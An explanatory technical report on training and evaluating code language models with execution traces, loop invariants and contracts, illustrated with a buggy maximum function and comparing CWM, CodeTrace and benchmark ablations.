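# Training and guiding code models with execution traces and inferred invariants

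## Execution traces, invariants and contracts explained

A code model is a large language model that writes and edits computer programs. It learns to do this mostly by predicting how program text continues. A human programmer also has some idea of which lines execute when the code runs, in what order, and what value each variable has along the way. Meta's FAIR CodeGen team argued in *CWM* (2025), the paper on its Code World Model, that mastering code requires knowing both what code looks like and what it does when it runs, and that ordinary training on text teaches only the first.

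Researchers have tried to teach models about runtime behaviour in two ways. They train models on records of programs running, and they train models to state properties that a program should keep, which they then check against real runs. After training, they also use these records and properties to choose between candidate programs or to repair a faulty one. They hope that a model that understands runtime behaviour better will write better code, and that its code will violate fewer of these properties. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

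### A function with a bug

The Python function below should return the largest number in a list.

```
def largest(nums):
    m = 0
    for x in nums:
        if x > m:
            m = x
    return m
```

The function goes through the list, replacing `m` whenever it finds a larger number. It correctly returns 4 on `[3, 1, 4]` and 2 on `[2]`, but on `[-5, -2]` it returns 0 instead of -2. The bug is in the first line of the body, which sets `m` to 0, because no negative number is greater than 0. A programmer who tried only the first two lists would think the function worked.

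The program state is the set of values that a program's variables have at one moment of a run. An execution trace is the recorded sequence of executed lines and program states for one run on one input. Here is the trace of `largest` on `[3, 1, 4]`:

| Step | Line executed | `x` afterwards | `m` afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `m = 0` | none yet | 0 |
| 2 | `for x in nums` | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | `if x > m` (true) | 3 | 0 |
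| 4 | `m = x` | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | `for x in nums` | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | `if x > m` (false) | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | `for x in nums` | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | `if x > m` (true) | 4 | 3 |
| 9 | `m = x` | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | `for x in nums` (list finished) | 4 | 4 |
| 11 | `return m` | 4 | 4 |

At the start and after each pass through the loop, `m` is 0, 3, 3, 4. On `[-5, -2]`, `m` is 0, 0, 0, which makes the bug easy to see.

Output prediction is the task of stating what given code returns on a given input without running it. Trace prediction also requires the intermediate states. A model can often get the output right without following the run. The name `largest` and the shape of the loop suggest a maximum, so a model can easily guess 4 for `[3, 1, 4]`. Guessing the maximum fails on `[-5, -2]`, where it gives -2 but the code returns 0. In this report, simulated execution means using a model's own prediction of a run in place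 of running the code.

### Preconditions, postconditions and violations

A precondition is what must be true of the inputs for a function's behaviour to be defined. For `largest` it is that the list is not empty, since an empty list has no largest number. A postcondition is what must be true when the function returns, if its precondition held. For `largest` it has two clauses:

- the result is in the list;
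- the result is at least as big as every number in the list.

*Loop invariants* (Furia, Meyer and Velder, 2012), a survey of 21 standard algorithms, defines the maximum of an array by the same two clauses and requires the array to have at least one element. Neither clause is enough alone. A function that always returned the first element would satisfy the first clause. The buggy `largest` satisfies the second on every input, because 0 is bigger than any negative number. Together the clauses form a complete specification, which accepts the right outputs and rejects all others.

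A piece of code's contract consists of its preconditions, postconditions and invariants. A property violation is a run in which the code breaks a stated property on an input that meets the precondition. The call `largest([-5, -2])` is a violation because the list is non-empty and the buggy function returns 0, which is not in the list. The function also returns 0 on the empty list, but that is not a violation because an empty list does not meet the precondition.

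### What a loop invariant has to do

A loop invariant is a property that is true before a loop starts and after every iteration. The natural one here is "`m` is the largest of the numbers looked at so far". It fits the corrected function, which starts from the first element:

```
def largest(nums):
    m = nums[0]
    for x in nums[1:]:
        if x > m:
            m = x
    return m
```

A useful loop invariant has to pass three checks.

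1. It holds on entry. Before the loop the function has looked at one number, `nums[0]`, and `m` equals it.
2. It survives each iteration. Suppose `m` is the largest of the first *k* numbers. The loop body leaves `m` as the larger of its old value and the next number, which makes it the largest of the first *k* + 1.
3. It implies the postcondition at exit. The loop stops when it has gone through the entire list, and the largest number looked at so far is then the largest in the list.

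Programming students learn the same list; it appears in course slides from the University of Washington (2016). Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLFORGE*, apply it to invariants that a language model writes for an automatic verifier. Furia and colleagues put the first two checks into a classic rule of inference:

```
if    {P} Init {Inv}   and   {Inv and not Exit} Body {Inv}
then  {P} loop {Inv and Exit}
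```

The notation `{A} code {B}` means that if A is true before the code runs, and the code finishes, then B is true afterwards. Proving that a loop finishes requires a separate argument, usually that some quantity, such as the count of numbers still to visit, shrinks with every iteration and cannot shrink forever.

The buggy version fails the first check because it sets `m` to 0 before reading any numbers. The error disappears after one iteration on `[3, 1, 4]` but remains throughout on `[-5, -2]`. The buggy loop does have a valid invariant, "`m` is the largest of 0 and the numbers looked at so far", which passes the first two checks. It fails the third because at exit it implies only that the result is the larger of 0 and the true maximum. So a model can write a correct loop invariant that is useless for showing that the function does its job. Furia and colleagues therefore derive invariants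 from the postcondition. They replace the fixed upper end in "the maximum of the whole array" with a moving index to get "the maximum up to *i*".

### Proved for all runs, or observed in some

The three-step argument above is a proof because it covers every non-empty list of numbers without anyone having to run the function. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the programmer writes the contract next to the code and the verifier tries to find such a proof automatically. The official Dafny guide contrasts this with writing the property in a comment, where no one could tell whether the code had it.

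A likely invariant is a property that held in every observed run but may not hold in all runs. Tools such as Daikon, described by Ernst, Perkins and colleagues (2007) in *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants*, infer likely invariants from recorded executions. *Inferring Loop Invariants by Mutation, Dynamic Analysis, and Static Checking* (2014) treats them only as candidates because any set of recorded executions is finite. *Invalidator* (2023), a paper on judging automatic bug fixes, uses them as a practical substitute for true invariants, which are hard to obtain in real projects.

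From the runs on `[3, 1, 4]` and `[2]`, a tool of this kind could infer all of the following about the buggy function:

| Likely invariant | Is it part of the real contract? | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| The list is not empty | Yes, the precondition | A call with an empty list |
| The result is in the list | Yes, a postcondition | The buggy code, on `[-5, -2]` |
| The result is at least every element | Yes, a postcondition | Neither version |
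| The result is at least 0 | No, spurious | The correct code, on `[-5, -2]` |
| The result is the last element | No, spurious | Both versions, on `[4, 1]` |
| The result is even | No, spurious | Both versions, on `[3]` |

A spurious invariant is a likely invariant that holds in the observed runs but is either not true of the program in general or not intended. The last two rows hold only because of the lists chosen for the tests, and a few more runs would remove them. More runs of the buggy function would not remove "the result is at least 0", because it is true on every input, and a verifier could prove it. It is still spurious because the function was not meant to behave that way. Used as a check on new code, it would reject the correct function and pass the buggy one.

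Recording more runs of the buggy code can make the inferred invariants worse. If the tool also records the run on `[-5, -2]`, where the function returns 0, it drops "the result is in the list", which no longer holds in every run, but keeps "the result is at least 0". The inferred invariants describe what the code does, including the bug. Only an outside source of intent, such as a correct implementation, an expected answer or a person, can supply what the code should do. A proof also depends on intent, because it shows only that the code satisfies the stated property, which may be the wrong one.

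### How developers train a code model

Training happens in stages, and *CWM* describes them in detail for one 32-billion-parameter model. In general pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) over 8 trillion tokens of mostly English material, about 30% of it code. Mid-training, a stage between general pretraining and fine-tuning, then trains the model on a large specialised dataset. For CWM this was another 5 trillion tokens. Data about running code, mainly execution traces and records of software agents working in real repositories, made up 30% of the mix. General code made up 40%, and the rest repeated the pretraining mix to preserve the model's general abilities.

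The third stage is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples of tasks with their desired answers. The team used 100 billion tokens for this stage. The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts a problem and an automatic check scores the attempt. On contest problems, CWM received a reward of 1 if its program passed every test within the time and memory limits and followed the answer format, and -1 otherwise. This kind of reward can only penalize bugs that the tests expose. If `[3, 1, 4]` and `[2]` were the only tests, the buggy `largest` would pass and earn the full reward.

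CWM's training introduced traces in the second stage, but fine-tuning examples can also contain them, and rewards can be given for correct predictions as well as for working programs. When training combines several of these components, the final model's score cannot show what each one contributed. Measuring that requires an ablation, which compares training runs that differ in one component.

### What the benchmarks measure

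The main benchmarks test either whether a model can predict what code does or whether it can write code that works.

*CRUXEval* belongs to the first group. Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024) had a model generate many short Python functions with inputs, ran them to get the outputs, and filtered out any that needed heavy arithmetic or much memory. They kept 800 functions of 3 to 13 lines. In output prediction, the model being tested gets a function and an input and must write the output. In input prediction, it gets the function and an output and must find an input that produces that output. For the buggy `largest` on `[-5, -2]`, the correct output prediction is 0, because the task tests what the code does, even if its author intended something else. GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning scored 81% on output prediction in early 2024. *CWM* reports 94.3%, which leaves little room for newer models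 to score higher.

HumanEval tests generation. It comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, and consists of 164 hand-written problems. The model sees a function's name, arguments and description, writes the body, and passes if the result survives the unit tests, 7.7 per problem on average. The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems solved by a single generated answer. Chen and colleagues estimate the general form, pass@k, by drawing *n* answers to a problem, counting the *c* correct ones, and computing

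pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

averaged over problems, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The fraction is the chance that *k* answers picked from the *n* are all wrong. For *k* = 1 the formula reduces to *c*/*n*.

*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), a similar collection of 974 simple Python tasks. Each task has only three test cases, so a function with a bug like the one in `largest` could easily pass them.

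*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses harder problems from programming contests. Each problem has a release date, so evaluators can restrict a test to problems published after a model's training data ends. By May 2024 the collection had 511 problems, with about 17 tests each. Its best-known part is code generation, scored by pass@1 on unseen tests. The other three are repairing a faulty program, "code execution", and "test output prediction". Code execution is the same task as CRUXEval's output prediction, but *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes LiveCodeBench's functions as human-written and more complex than CRUXEval's. In test output prediction, the model sees the problem statement and an input but no code. For the input `[-5, -2]`, the right answer would be 0 in code execution on the buggy function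 and -2 in test output prediction. Unless the part is named, a "LiveCodeBench score" could refer to either prediction or generation.

SWE-bench Verified tests models on whole projects rather than single functions. The original *SWE-bench* (2023) took 2,294 reported issues from 12 popular Python repositories. The model receives the codebase and the issue text and must edit the code to resolve the issue. Hidden tests then check that the fix works and that nothing else has broken. For the Verified version, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems and kept 500.

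That benchmark is now less trusted. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. The frontier models OpenAI tested could also reproduce original fixes or problem details from memory. OpenAI stopped reporting the score, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Memorization probably distorts an ablation less than a ranking of rival models, because both training runs in an ablation can share the same earlier exposure to the problems.

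A model can be good at writing code but poor at predicting what code will do when run. In 2021 the largest model that Austin and colleagues tested wrote working solutions to 59.6% of the MBPP problems, but it generally could not predict a program's output, even after fine-tuning on that task. Gu and colleagues found something similar in WizardCoder 34B, which is the open model Code Llama 34B trained further on data from OpenAI's models. WizardCoder scored 73.2% on HumanEval, compared with 53.7% for Code Llama, but did no better on CRUXEval. Among models without such extra training, scores on the two benchmarks tended to rise together. But larger models tend to be better at both tasks, so we can't conclude from this correlation that practice at predicting runs makes a model write better code.

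## Why traces are used in training, and how they are prepared

Gupta, Prasad and Panda (2026) point out in *CodeAlchemy* that a model that reads `x = foo(y)` learns the syntax but not which values `x` takes or which branches `foo` executes. In *Beyond the Autoregressive Horizon*, a survey of alternative model designs for code, Maharaj, Saxena and Tamilselvam (2026) say this gap is why models write programs that look plausible but do the wrong thing. Training on traces is a natural way to make a model better at predicting what happens when a program runs, but it is less clear why it should make the model better at writing programs. There are three main reasons to expect that it would, and each implies different experimental results.

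### Three reasons to expect better code

The most ambitious reason for training on traces is to teach the model how code behaves, so that it writes better code even when nobody asks it for a trace. To predict that `m` is still 0 after `largest` has read -5, a model has to keep track of what the assignment and the comparison do. It may then use that knowledge when it writes code. Meta's team started from this premise in *CWM*, putting traces into mid-training so that reinforcement learning would start from a model that already knew how Python behaves. If they are right, a trace-trained model should write better code than an identical model given the same amount of training on ordinary code, when neither writes out a trace at test time.

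A model could also use simulated execution while it works. It might draft `largest`, simulate it on `[-5, -2]`, get 0, notice that 0 is not in the list and rewrite the first line. In one example from *CWM*, the model wrote a C++ solution to a contest problem, worked out what the program should print for five small inputs, then ran it and compared the results. If traces help in this way, they should help only when the model writes out its simulation before settling on an answer, and more accurate simulations should help more.

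The remaining reason to train on traces is that they provide more feedback. A test suite gives a single pass or fail for a whole program. The trace of `largest` on `[3, 1, 4]` has eleven steps, and the model must correctly predict the next line and the variables' values at each one. A model trained on traces should therefore need fewer examples to reach a given score, and it should learn more from full traces than from only the final outputs of the same runs.

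An early experiment separates the effect of extra feedback from the effect of writing out the steps. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models to write intermediate steps in a "scratchpad" before answering. On long addition, this worked far better than answering directly. When they then trained the scratchpad models to give the sum directly, the earlier training brought no significant benefit. The models apparently needed to write the steps while answering, which favours the simulation account over the other two. But addition is a much narrower task than programming, and the largest model in the addition experiments had only about a billion parameters.

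### Reasons for doubt

Predicting a run means following given code, where each step of a deterministic program has one right result, whereas writing a program means finding one of the many programs that achieve a goal. A model can trace the buggy `largest` correctly to its return value of 0, and nothing in the trace would show that 0 is wrong. If the two skills have little in common, trace training will improve output prediction and leave code generation unchanged. It could even make generation worse. After trace training, the model of Nye and colleagues solved 54% of MBPP tasks within 80 attempts, compared with 62% for the original model.

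Some training data is meant to connect the two problems. *SemCoder* (Ding, Kaiser and colleagues, 2024) includes examples of backward reasoning, in which the model sees a function and its output, reasons about what must have been true earlier, and proposes an input. *CWM* goes further in a few early demonstrations. Given only a description of a function, or some assertions about it, the model predicts a trace of the function as if it existed, then assembles the function from the lines in that trace.

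A second worry is that a model may learn what traces look like without learning what code does. Most variables don't change at most steps, so a model that copies the previous state gets much of a trace right. If that is all it has learned, its accuracy should collapse on long runs, on functions with misleading names, or when the trace format changes. Format can also hide real ability. When Nye and colleagues showed an untrained model three example traces and asked for another, it kept calling the final result `v0` instead of `output`. It scored close to zero when they checked the value of `output` and 26.5% when they checked `v0`.

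The most direct objection is that computers already run code, quickly and exactly. A model with access to Python has little reason to guess what `largest` returns. *CWM* answers that a model could trace code that cannot run, or work where no live environment exists. However, its training traces all come from code that did run, so the skill would have to carry over to code unlike the training data. If this objection is right, simulated execution should add little wherever the model can run the program, and any gain should come from cases where it can't. *NEXT* (Ni, Allamanis and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by putting a real trace in the prompt and training the model to reason about it when repairing a bug, so the model doesn't have to predict the run.

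### Getting code that runs

Most public code does not run on its own because it needs files, packages or inputs that are missing. Liu, Lu and colleagues therefore used programming contest submissions in *Code Execution with Pre-trained Language Models* (2023). Even code that a language model writes to be self-contained often fails to run. Ding and colleagues tried to run 43,100 Python solutions from an existing synthetic dataset, and about 27% failed, most often because a module was missing.

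When runnable programs are scarce, researchers can make more by editing existing ones or having a model write new ones. Liu and colleagues defined twelve kinds of edit, such as swapping `break` and `continue` or reversing a loop, and kept the altered programs that still ran. Nye and colleagues had their model write 80 attempts at each of 374 tasks, which produced 17,000 new programs. These didn't have to solve the task, because the trace of an incorrect program, such as the buggy `largest`, is still an accurate record of what the program does and can be used for training.

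*CWM* draws on three supplies of code and then rewrites some of the traces in plain English:

| Source | Where the inputs come from | What the team kept |
|---|---|---|
| Python functions found online | Fuzzing and a Llama 3 model | Over 120 million traced functions |
| Contest solutions written by a Llama 3.1 model | Tests supplied with the problems | 70,000 traces of 33,000 programs |
| Whole repositories | The projects' own unit tests | About 70,000 traced versions |
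| English rewrites of function and contest traces | Same runs as above | 75 million and 110,000 rewrites |

The repositories took the most work because each project needed a packaged environment with everything required to run its tests. A software agent built some of these by reading the project's documentation and trying to get the tests to pass. Others came from the build instructions that projects already keep for automatic testing on GitHub. The two methods produced over 35,000 environments, and the team could trace the tests in more than 21,000 of them. For some projects, the team also tried up to 40 older versions but kept at most four successful ones per project so that no project would dominate the data.

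### Inputs, recording and filtering

Fuzzing means generating many inputs automatically, often by randomly changing known ones. *What I cannot execute, I do not understand* (Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Meta project, combined fuzzing with tests written by an 8-billion-parameter model to get about six inputs for each of 300,000 functions. The researchers discarded inputs that caused errors and filtered the rest by line coverage (the share of lines that the tests execute) and similarity between tests.

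Discarding runs that end in errors leaves a model with no examples of what happens when a precondition fails. The corrected `largest`, for instance, crashes on an empty list, the case its precondition excludes. CWM's format includes exceptions, and Nye and colleagues eventually extended theirs to end a trace with the error message.

The next step is to instrument the program, which means adding a way to record what it does as it runs. Python's built-in hook for this, `sys.settrace`, calls a function the programmer supplies whenever the interpreter enters a function, reaches a new line or returns. Ni and colleagues use it, as do Armengol-Estapé and colleagues. CWM's tracer likewise records the local variables at each interpreter event. It does not record global variables or effects outside the program, so the trace of a function that only writes to a file shows almost nothing of what the function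 did.

Unit tests in a repository produce long runs through many functions. *CWM* cuts these into traces of single functions. When one function calls another, the pipeline randomly either includes the inner call in the same trace or makes it a separate one, so that the model trains on runs at different levels of detail. The pipeline also collects the source code the model needs to predict each trace.

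To build CodeTrace, the execution part of CodeAlchemy, Gupta and colleagues had a language model rewrite 4 million source files in 14 languages, adding 15 to 25 print statements to each. Another prompt produced a script with three to five tests. Each printed event has a type, such as function entry, loop, branch or error, along with a location and some of the program state. The researchers prompted the model to include some events that are hard to guess from the source text, such as one that fires only when a stack has grown or shrunk by more than five items. This method needs no separate tracer for each language, but it records only what the added statements print.

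Both projects throw away much of what they collect. For contest solutions, the *CWM* team dropped traces with more than 10,000 line events or more than 1 MB of data, which helped to cut 262,000 programs to 33,000. Gupta and colleagues ran every file three times with identical random seeds and removed it if the traces were empty or differed. That eliminated about 75% of the files and left 1.3 million pairs of code and trace, covering 5,430 libraries. (Removing exactly 75% of 4 million would leave 1 million, so the percentage must be approximate or have a different base.)

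These filters favour short, repeatable programs. Code that depends on the time of day, a network or the order in which threads run will rarely pass the three-run check, and a size limit removes long loops. Any benefit from trace training may therefore be easier to find on small functions than on large applications. CWM's repository traces reduce this bias, but they are few compared with its 120 million functions.

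### One run in seven formats

A language model needs the trace as text, and there are many ways to write one. The examples below all show the buggy `largest` on `[-5, -2]`. The scratchpad of Nye and colleagues alternates between the full state and the next line:

```
state: {"nums": [-5, -2]}
line:      m = 0
state: {"nums": [-5, -2], "m": 0}
line:      for x in nums:
state: {"nums": [-5, -2], "m": 0, "x": -5}
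line:          if x > m:
state: {"nums": [-5, -2], "m": 0, "x": -5}
line:      for x in nums:
state: {"nums": [-5, -2], "m": 0, "x": -2}
line:          if x > m:
state: {"nums": [-5, -2], "m": 0, "x": -2}
line:      for x in nums:
state: {"nums": [-5, -2], "m": 0, "x": -2}
line:      return m
state: {"output": 0}
```

This is complete but wasteful, since 14 of the 19 values are copies of earlier ones. For a list of 100 negative numbers, the scratchpad would contain the whole list 203 times. Nye and colleagues' model could write at most 512 tokens, so they tested it on the 212 of 500 MBPP tasks whose traces fit within that limit.

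CodeExecutor, the model that Liu and colleagues trained, writes a separate list of line numbers and states. It doesn't repeat the code, but it still repeats the variables:

```
line 2:  nums: [-5, -2]; m: 0
line 3:  nums: [-5, -2]; m: 0; x: -5
line 4:  nums: [-5, -2]; m: 0; x: -5
line 3:  nums: [-5, -2]; m: 0; x: -2
line 4:  nums: [-5, -2]; m: 0; x: -2
line 3:  nums: [-5, -2]; m: 0; x: -2
line 6:  nums: [-5, -2]; m: 0; x: -2
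```

Ding, Steenhoek and colleagues (2024), in *TRACED*, gave up exact values. They argued that real values vary so widely that a model tends to memorize individual cases. In C, the language of their example, a variable that the program hasn't set yet can hold any leftover number. They sorted values into 30 categories and kept only the last execution of each line. Their model does not write a trace. It reads the code and input and predicts a label for each variable, along with whether the line ran. Adapted to Python, the labels would look like this:

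```
m = 0             m: zero
for x in nums:    x: regular negative; nums: initialised array
if x > m:         x: regular negative; m: zero
m = x             not executed, values unknown
return m          m: zero
```

"Regular negative" covers everything from -10,000 up to but not including 0. The labels show this bug clearly, since a list of negative numbers yields zero. They would not reveal the error in a function that returned 3 for `[3, 1, 4]`, because 3 and 4 are in the same category.

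NExT, the method of Ni and colleagues, keeps exact values but writes them as comments beside the code, numbered in order of execution:

```
def largest(nums):    # (0) nums=[-5, -2];
    m = 0             # (1) m=0;
    for x in nums:    # (2) x=-5; (3) x=-2;
        if x > m:
            m = x
    return m          # (4) __return__=0
```

The format shows only changes, so five values are enough. For longer loops, it replaces the middle iterations with dots. On the paper's repair benchmark, 95% of examples fitted into about 2,000 tokens in this format, compared with 60% for scratchpads. The format works well when the model reads a trace but is awkward when the model must predict one, because the comment beside the `for` line already contains values from later iterations.

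SemCoder learned from narration. A language model explained each run in words, after a summary of the function and its main properties:

> `m` starts at 0. In the first iteration `x` is -5, which is not greater than 0, so `m` stays 0. In the second, `x` is -2, and `m` again stays 0. The function returns 0.

Ding and colleagues kept a narration if its final output matched that of a real run. This check misses some errors in intermediate steps. For example, on the input `[2]`, a narrator could wrongly say that `m` starts as the first element and still finish with 2. The researchers found occasional faults of this kind when they read the narrations. Even so, training on narrations improved output prediction more than training on true traces of the same programs, which suggests that a readable format can matter more than perfect accuracy at every step.

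CWM learned from both styles. Its main format writes a variable's value only when it has changed, and two dots otherwise. Each row gives the state just before the line executes. The version here has plain words in place of the model's separator tokens:

```
call    {"nums": "[-5, -2]"}                    def largest(nums):
line    {"nums": ".."}                          m = 0
line    {"nums": "..", "m": "0"}                for x in nums:
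line    {"nums": "..", "m": "..", "x": "-5"}    if x > m:
line    {"nums": "..", "m": "..", "x": ".."}    for x in nums:
line    {"nums": "..", "m": "..", "x": "-2"}    if x > m:
line    {"nums": "..", "m": "..", "x": ".."}    for x in nums:
line    {"nums": "..", "m": "..", "x": ".."}    return m
return  "0"                                     return m
```

For its English versions, the *CWM* team had another model rewrite the real traces, so the narration was based on the true program states. The team expected narration to transfer more easily to ordinary reasoning about code, and it can also skip uninteresting iterations or mention the purpose of a step. But the strict format is shorter than free reasoning. On CRUXEval, CWM used an average of 497 tokens to predict a full trace and 1,164 to reason to an output in natural language.

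A CodeTrace log for the same run might read:

```
TRACE:IN:largest:nums=[-5, -2]
TRACE:LOOP:largest:x=-5, m=0
TRACE:LOOP:largest:x=-2, m=0
TRACE:OUT:largest:0
```

The formats differ in what they omit:

| Format | Values written for this run | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Scratchpad (2021) | 19 | No local variables, but long runs do not fit |
| CodeExecutor (2023) | 20 | The text of the executed lines |
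| TRACED (2024) | One category per variable mention | Exact values and all but the last execution of a line |
| NExT (2024) | 5 | Unchanged values and the middle of long loops |
| SemCoder (2024) | Varies | Whatever the narrator skips |
| CWM (2025) | 5, plus dots | Unchanged values, global variables and outside effects |
| CodeTrace (2026) | Varies | Everything that the added statements do not print |

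Omitting unchanged values does not seem to hurt accuracy. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues compared full scratchpads with a changes-only version, and the two scored within a point of each other on CRUXEval. They also tried discarding the history, so that the model predicts the next state from the current one alone. This helped on very long runs, some of them 14,000 steps long, but the state then has to include the position in each loop. On `[3, 3]`, `x` and `m` are both 3 after the first pass and again after the second, so without a counter the state doesn't show whether the loop is finished.

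Designs from before 2025 are now mostly of historical interest. CodeTrace keeps CodeExecutor's separate list of places and states but, unlike CodeExecutor, it does not record every line. Neither CWM nor CodeTrace uses inline comments or TRACED's value categories. Length is also less of a constraint than it was in 2021. CodeTrace has 7.4 billion tokens, or roughly 5,700 for each pair of program and trace, and CWM can process up to 131,000 tokens at once.

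## Supervised training with and without traces

To measure what traces add, researchers need an ablation in which the control model trains on the same number of tokens, with other data in place of the traces. If the control trains on fewer tokens, any advantage of the model trained with traces could come from the extra training.

### Traces in mid-training

The largest comparison of this kind is in *CWM*. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 6 trillion tokens, then continued training it on another trillion in four ways. One version used none of the team's special datasets. The others added, one at a time, pull requests (proposed changes to projects on GitHub), Python execution traces, and trajectories (records of a software agent fixing bugs in real repositories).

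| Pull requests | Traces | Agent trajectories | CRUXEval output (%) | CRUXEval input (%) | NLL, human fixes | NLL, agent sessions | SWE-bench Verified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 45.4 | 44.1 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 14.6 |
| Yes | No | No | 44.6 | 45.8 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 18.6 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 73.9 | 51.5 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 18.4 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 74.5 | 54.8 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 22.1 |

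Negative log-likelihood (NLL) measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Here the texts are the real fixes for SWE-bench Verified problems and records of agents working on those problems. The SWE-bench Verified scores were measured after supervised fine-tuning, and all the others right after mid-training.

Training on traces raised output prediction by 29.3 points and input prediction by 5.7. The SWE-bench Verified score fell by 0.2 points, which is one problem out of 500, and the two NLL columns barely changed. Adding the agent trajectories then raised SWE-bench Verified by 3.7 points. The trajectories also contain runtime information, because they include the output of the agent's commands, about half of which the model was trained to predict. But they mostly show an agent reading files, editing them and running tests, which is what SWE-bench requires. The gain may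 be due to practice at the task rather than knowledge of how code runs.

Chance could hide a modest effect of traces. If two models score p₁ and p₂ on *n* problems, the standard error of the difference is roughly

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/*n* + p₂(1 − p₂)/*n* )

If two scores near 18.5% on 500 problems are independent, the standard error of their difference is 2.5 points. Here it is probably a little lower, because both models attempt the same problems and tend to fail on the same hard ones. Even so, the experiment could have missed a gain or loss of three or four points from traces, and the 3.7-point gain from agent trajectories is also uncertain. The 29-point gain in output prediction is about twelve standard errors, so chance cannot explain it.

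The ablation leaves several questions open:

- No version had traces alone, or agent trajectories without traces, so we can't tell whether traces made the trajectories more useful.
- The team did not report HumanEval, MBPP or any other test of writing single functions for these models.
- The 8B models never went through reinforcement learning, although the team expected traces to pay off by giving reinforcement learning a better starting point.
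- The table gives one result per data mix, with no repeated training runs.

Results from the finished 32B model don't answer these questions. It scored 68.6% on a version of LiveCodeBench where Qwen3-32B, an open model of the same size, scored 65.7%, but the two models differ in far more than whether they were trained on traces.

Gupta and colleagues ran a smaller comparison that does include function-level generation. They took a 3-billion-parameter model already trained on 12 trillion tokens and trained two versions of it on 100 billion more tokens each. One version used a mix of all their synthetic data, and the other used the same mix without CodeTrace.

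| Benchmark | Without traces | With traces |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 42.7 | 40.2 |
| MBPP | 31.0 | 38.6 |
| Generation in C++ | 37.6 | 40.9 |
| Generation in JavaScript | 55.9 | 55.8 |
| Generation in Java | 21.6 | 32.6 |
| Generation in Go | 17.8 | 53.6 |
| CRUXEval output | 38.5 | 40.8 |
| TraceEval | 0.75 | 12.10 |

The last row gives scores on the team's own test, in which a model must predict the log an instrumented program produces. The score measures how much of the real log the prediction reproduces.

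These results appear to be the best evidence that traces improve generation. The HumanEval score fell by 2.5 points, or four problems, but scores rose by 7.6 points on MBPP, 11 on Java and almost 36 on Go. Scores on stricter versions of HumanEval and MBPP moved in the same directions.

The big gains are hard to trust, though. The same table lists one model, trained only on developer tasks, in two places. Most of its scores match, but its Java score is 23.0 in one place and 0.0 in the other. Scores for Go range from 17.8 to 76.7 across the data mixes, and a model trained only on ordinary public code got 74.7, well above both versions here. The MBPP gains are also doubtful because of how functions are named. Gupta and colleagues explain that one of their datasets has function names rewritten in a standard style, while MBPP's tests call functions by odd names such as `is_Power_Of_Two`. A model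 can therefore write a working function and fail because it changed the name. A model trained on that dataset alone scored 5.6% on MBPP, compared with 58.7% for one trained on ordinary code. So traces may have partly repaired damage done by the rest of the mix, rather than taught the model to program better.

It is also unclear whether the traces cause the improvement. Each CodeTrace example pairs a trace with the program that produced it, so leaving out CodeTrace also removes 1.3 million working programs. A control trained on the programs without their traces would separate the effect of the traces from that of the programs.

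Training on CodeTrace alone gave poor results on almost everything except predicting logs. After 10 billion tokens, the model scored 18.9% on HumanEval and 0.8% on MBPP, while the same amount of synthetic question-and-answer data gave 42.7% and 34.7%. The model learned to write CodeTrace logs, scoring 13.55 on TraceEval, but it did not get better at predicting what a short Python function returns. Its CRUXEval output score was 31.6%, slightly below the 33.4% that 100 billion tokens of ordinary code produced.

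### Traces in fine-tuning

Armengol-Estapé and colleagues tested traces in supervised fine-tuning, which uses less data and is cheaper to repeat. They began with output prediction, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on the same program runs in the forms listed below. The next-state models see only the current state and predict the state after either a line of source code or a bytecode instruction, one of the smaller operations that Python translates each line into.

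| What the model learned to write | CRUXEval (%) | MBPP functions with nested loops (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The output only | 49.3 | 47.3 |
| All values after every line | 78.7 | 64.5 |
| Changed values after every line | 79.7 | 77.4 |
| The next state, by line | 73.3 | 73.1 |
| The next state, by instruction | 73.5 | 78.5 |

Every form of trace did far better than direct prediction. The choice of form mattered more on the MBPP functions, whose runs were about seven times as long as CRUXEval's. Those functions numbered slightly fewer than 100, so a gap of a few points corresponds to a difference of a few functions.

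Smaller steps are easier to predict, but a run has more of them. The line-by-line model predicted 96.3% of individual states correctly, and a CRUXEval run took about 8.3 lines. If errors were independent, it would get 0.963^8.3, or 73%, of whole runs right, almost exactly its score. The instruction-level model got 98.8% of states right but needed 38.8 steps per run, so the same calculation gives only 63%. It scored 73.5%, so its errors must have clustered in certain programs. Most of the models' mistakes on CRUXEval involved finding a character at some position in a string or applying a built-in string method. Splitting a line into instructions doesn't help with these, because the lookup or method call is still a single step.

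The team then tested whether traces improve code generation. They fine-tuned the base version of the model for 7,500 steps on ordinary coding examples, with or without traces mixed in, and did not let it write traces during the generation tests. The best version used 10% changed-values traces. Its HumanEval score rose from 56.7% to 58.5%, a gain of three problems, and its MBPP score from 52.2% to 53.0%. A version trained with line-by-line traces lost five HumanEval problems. The researchers concluded that traces did not conclusively improve results on coding benchmarks. *CWM* nevertheless cites their paper as evidence that traces improve general code generation.

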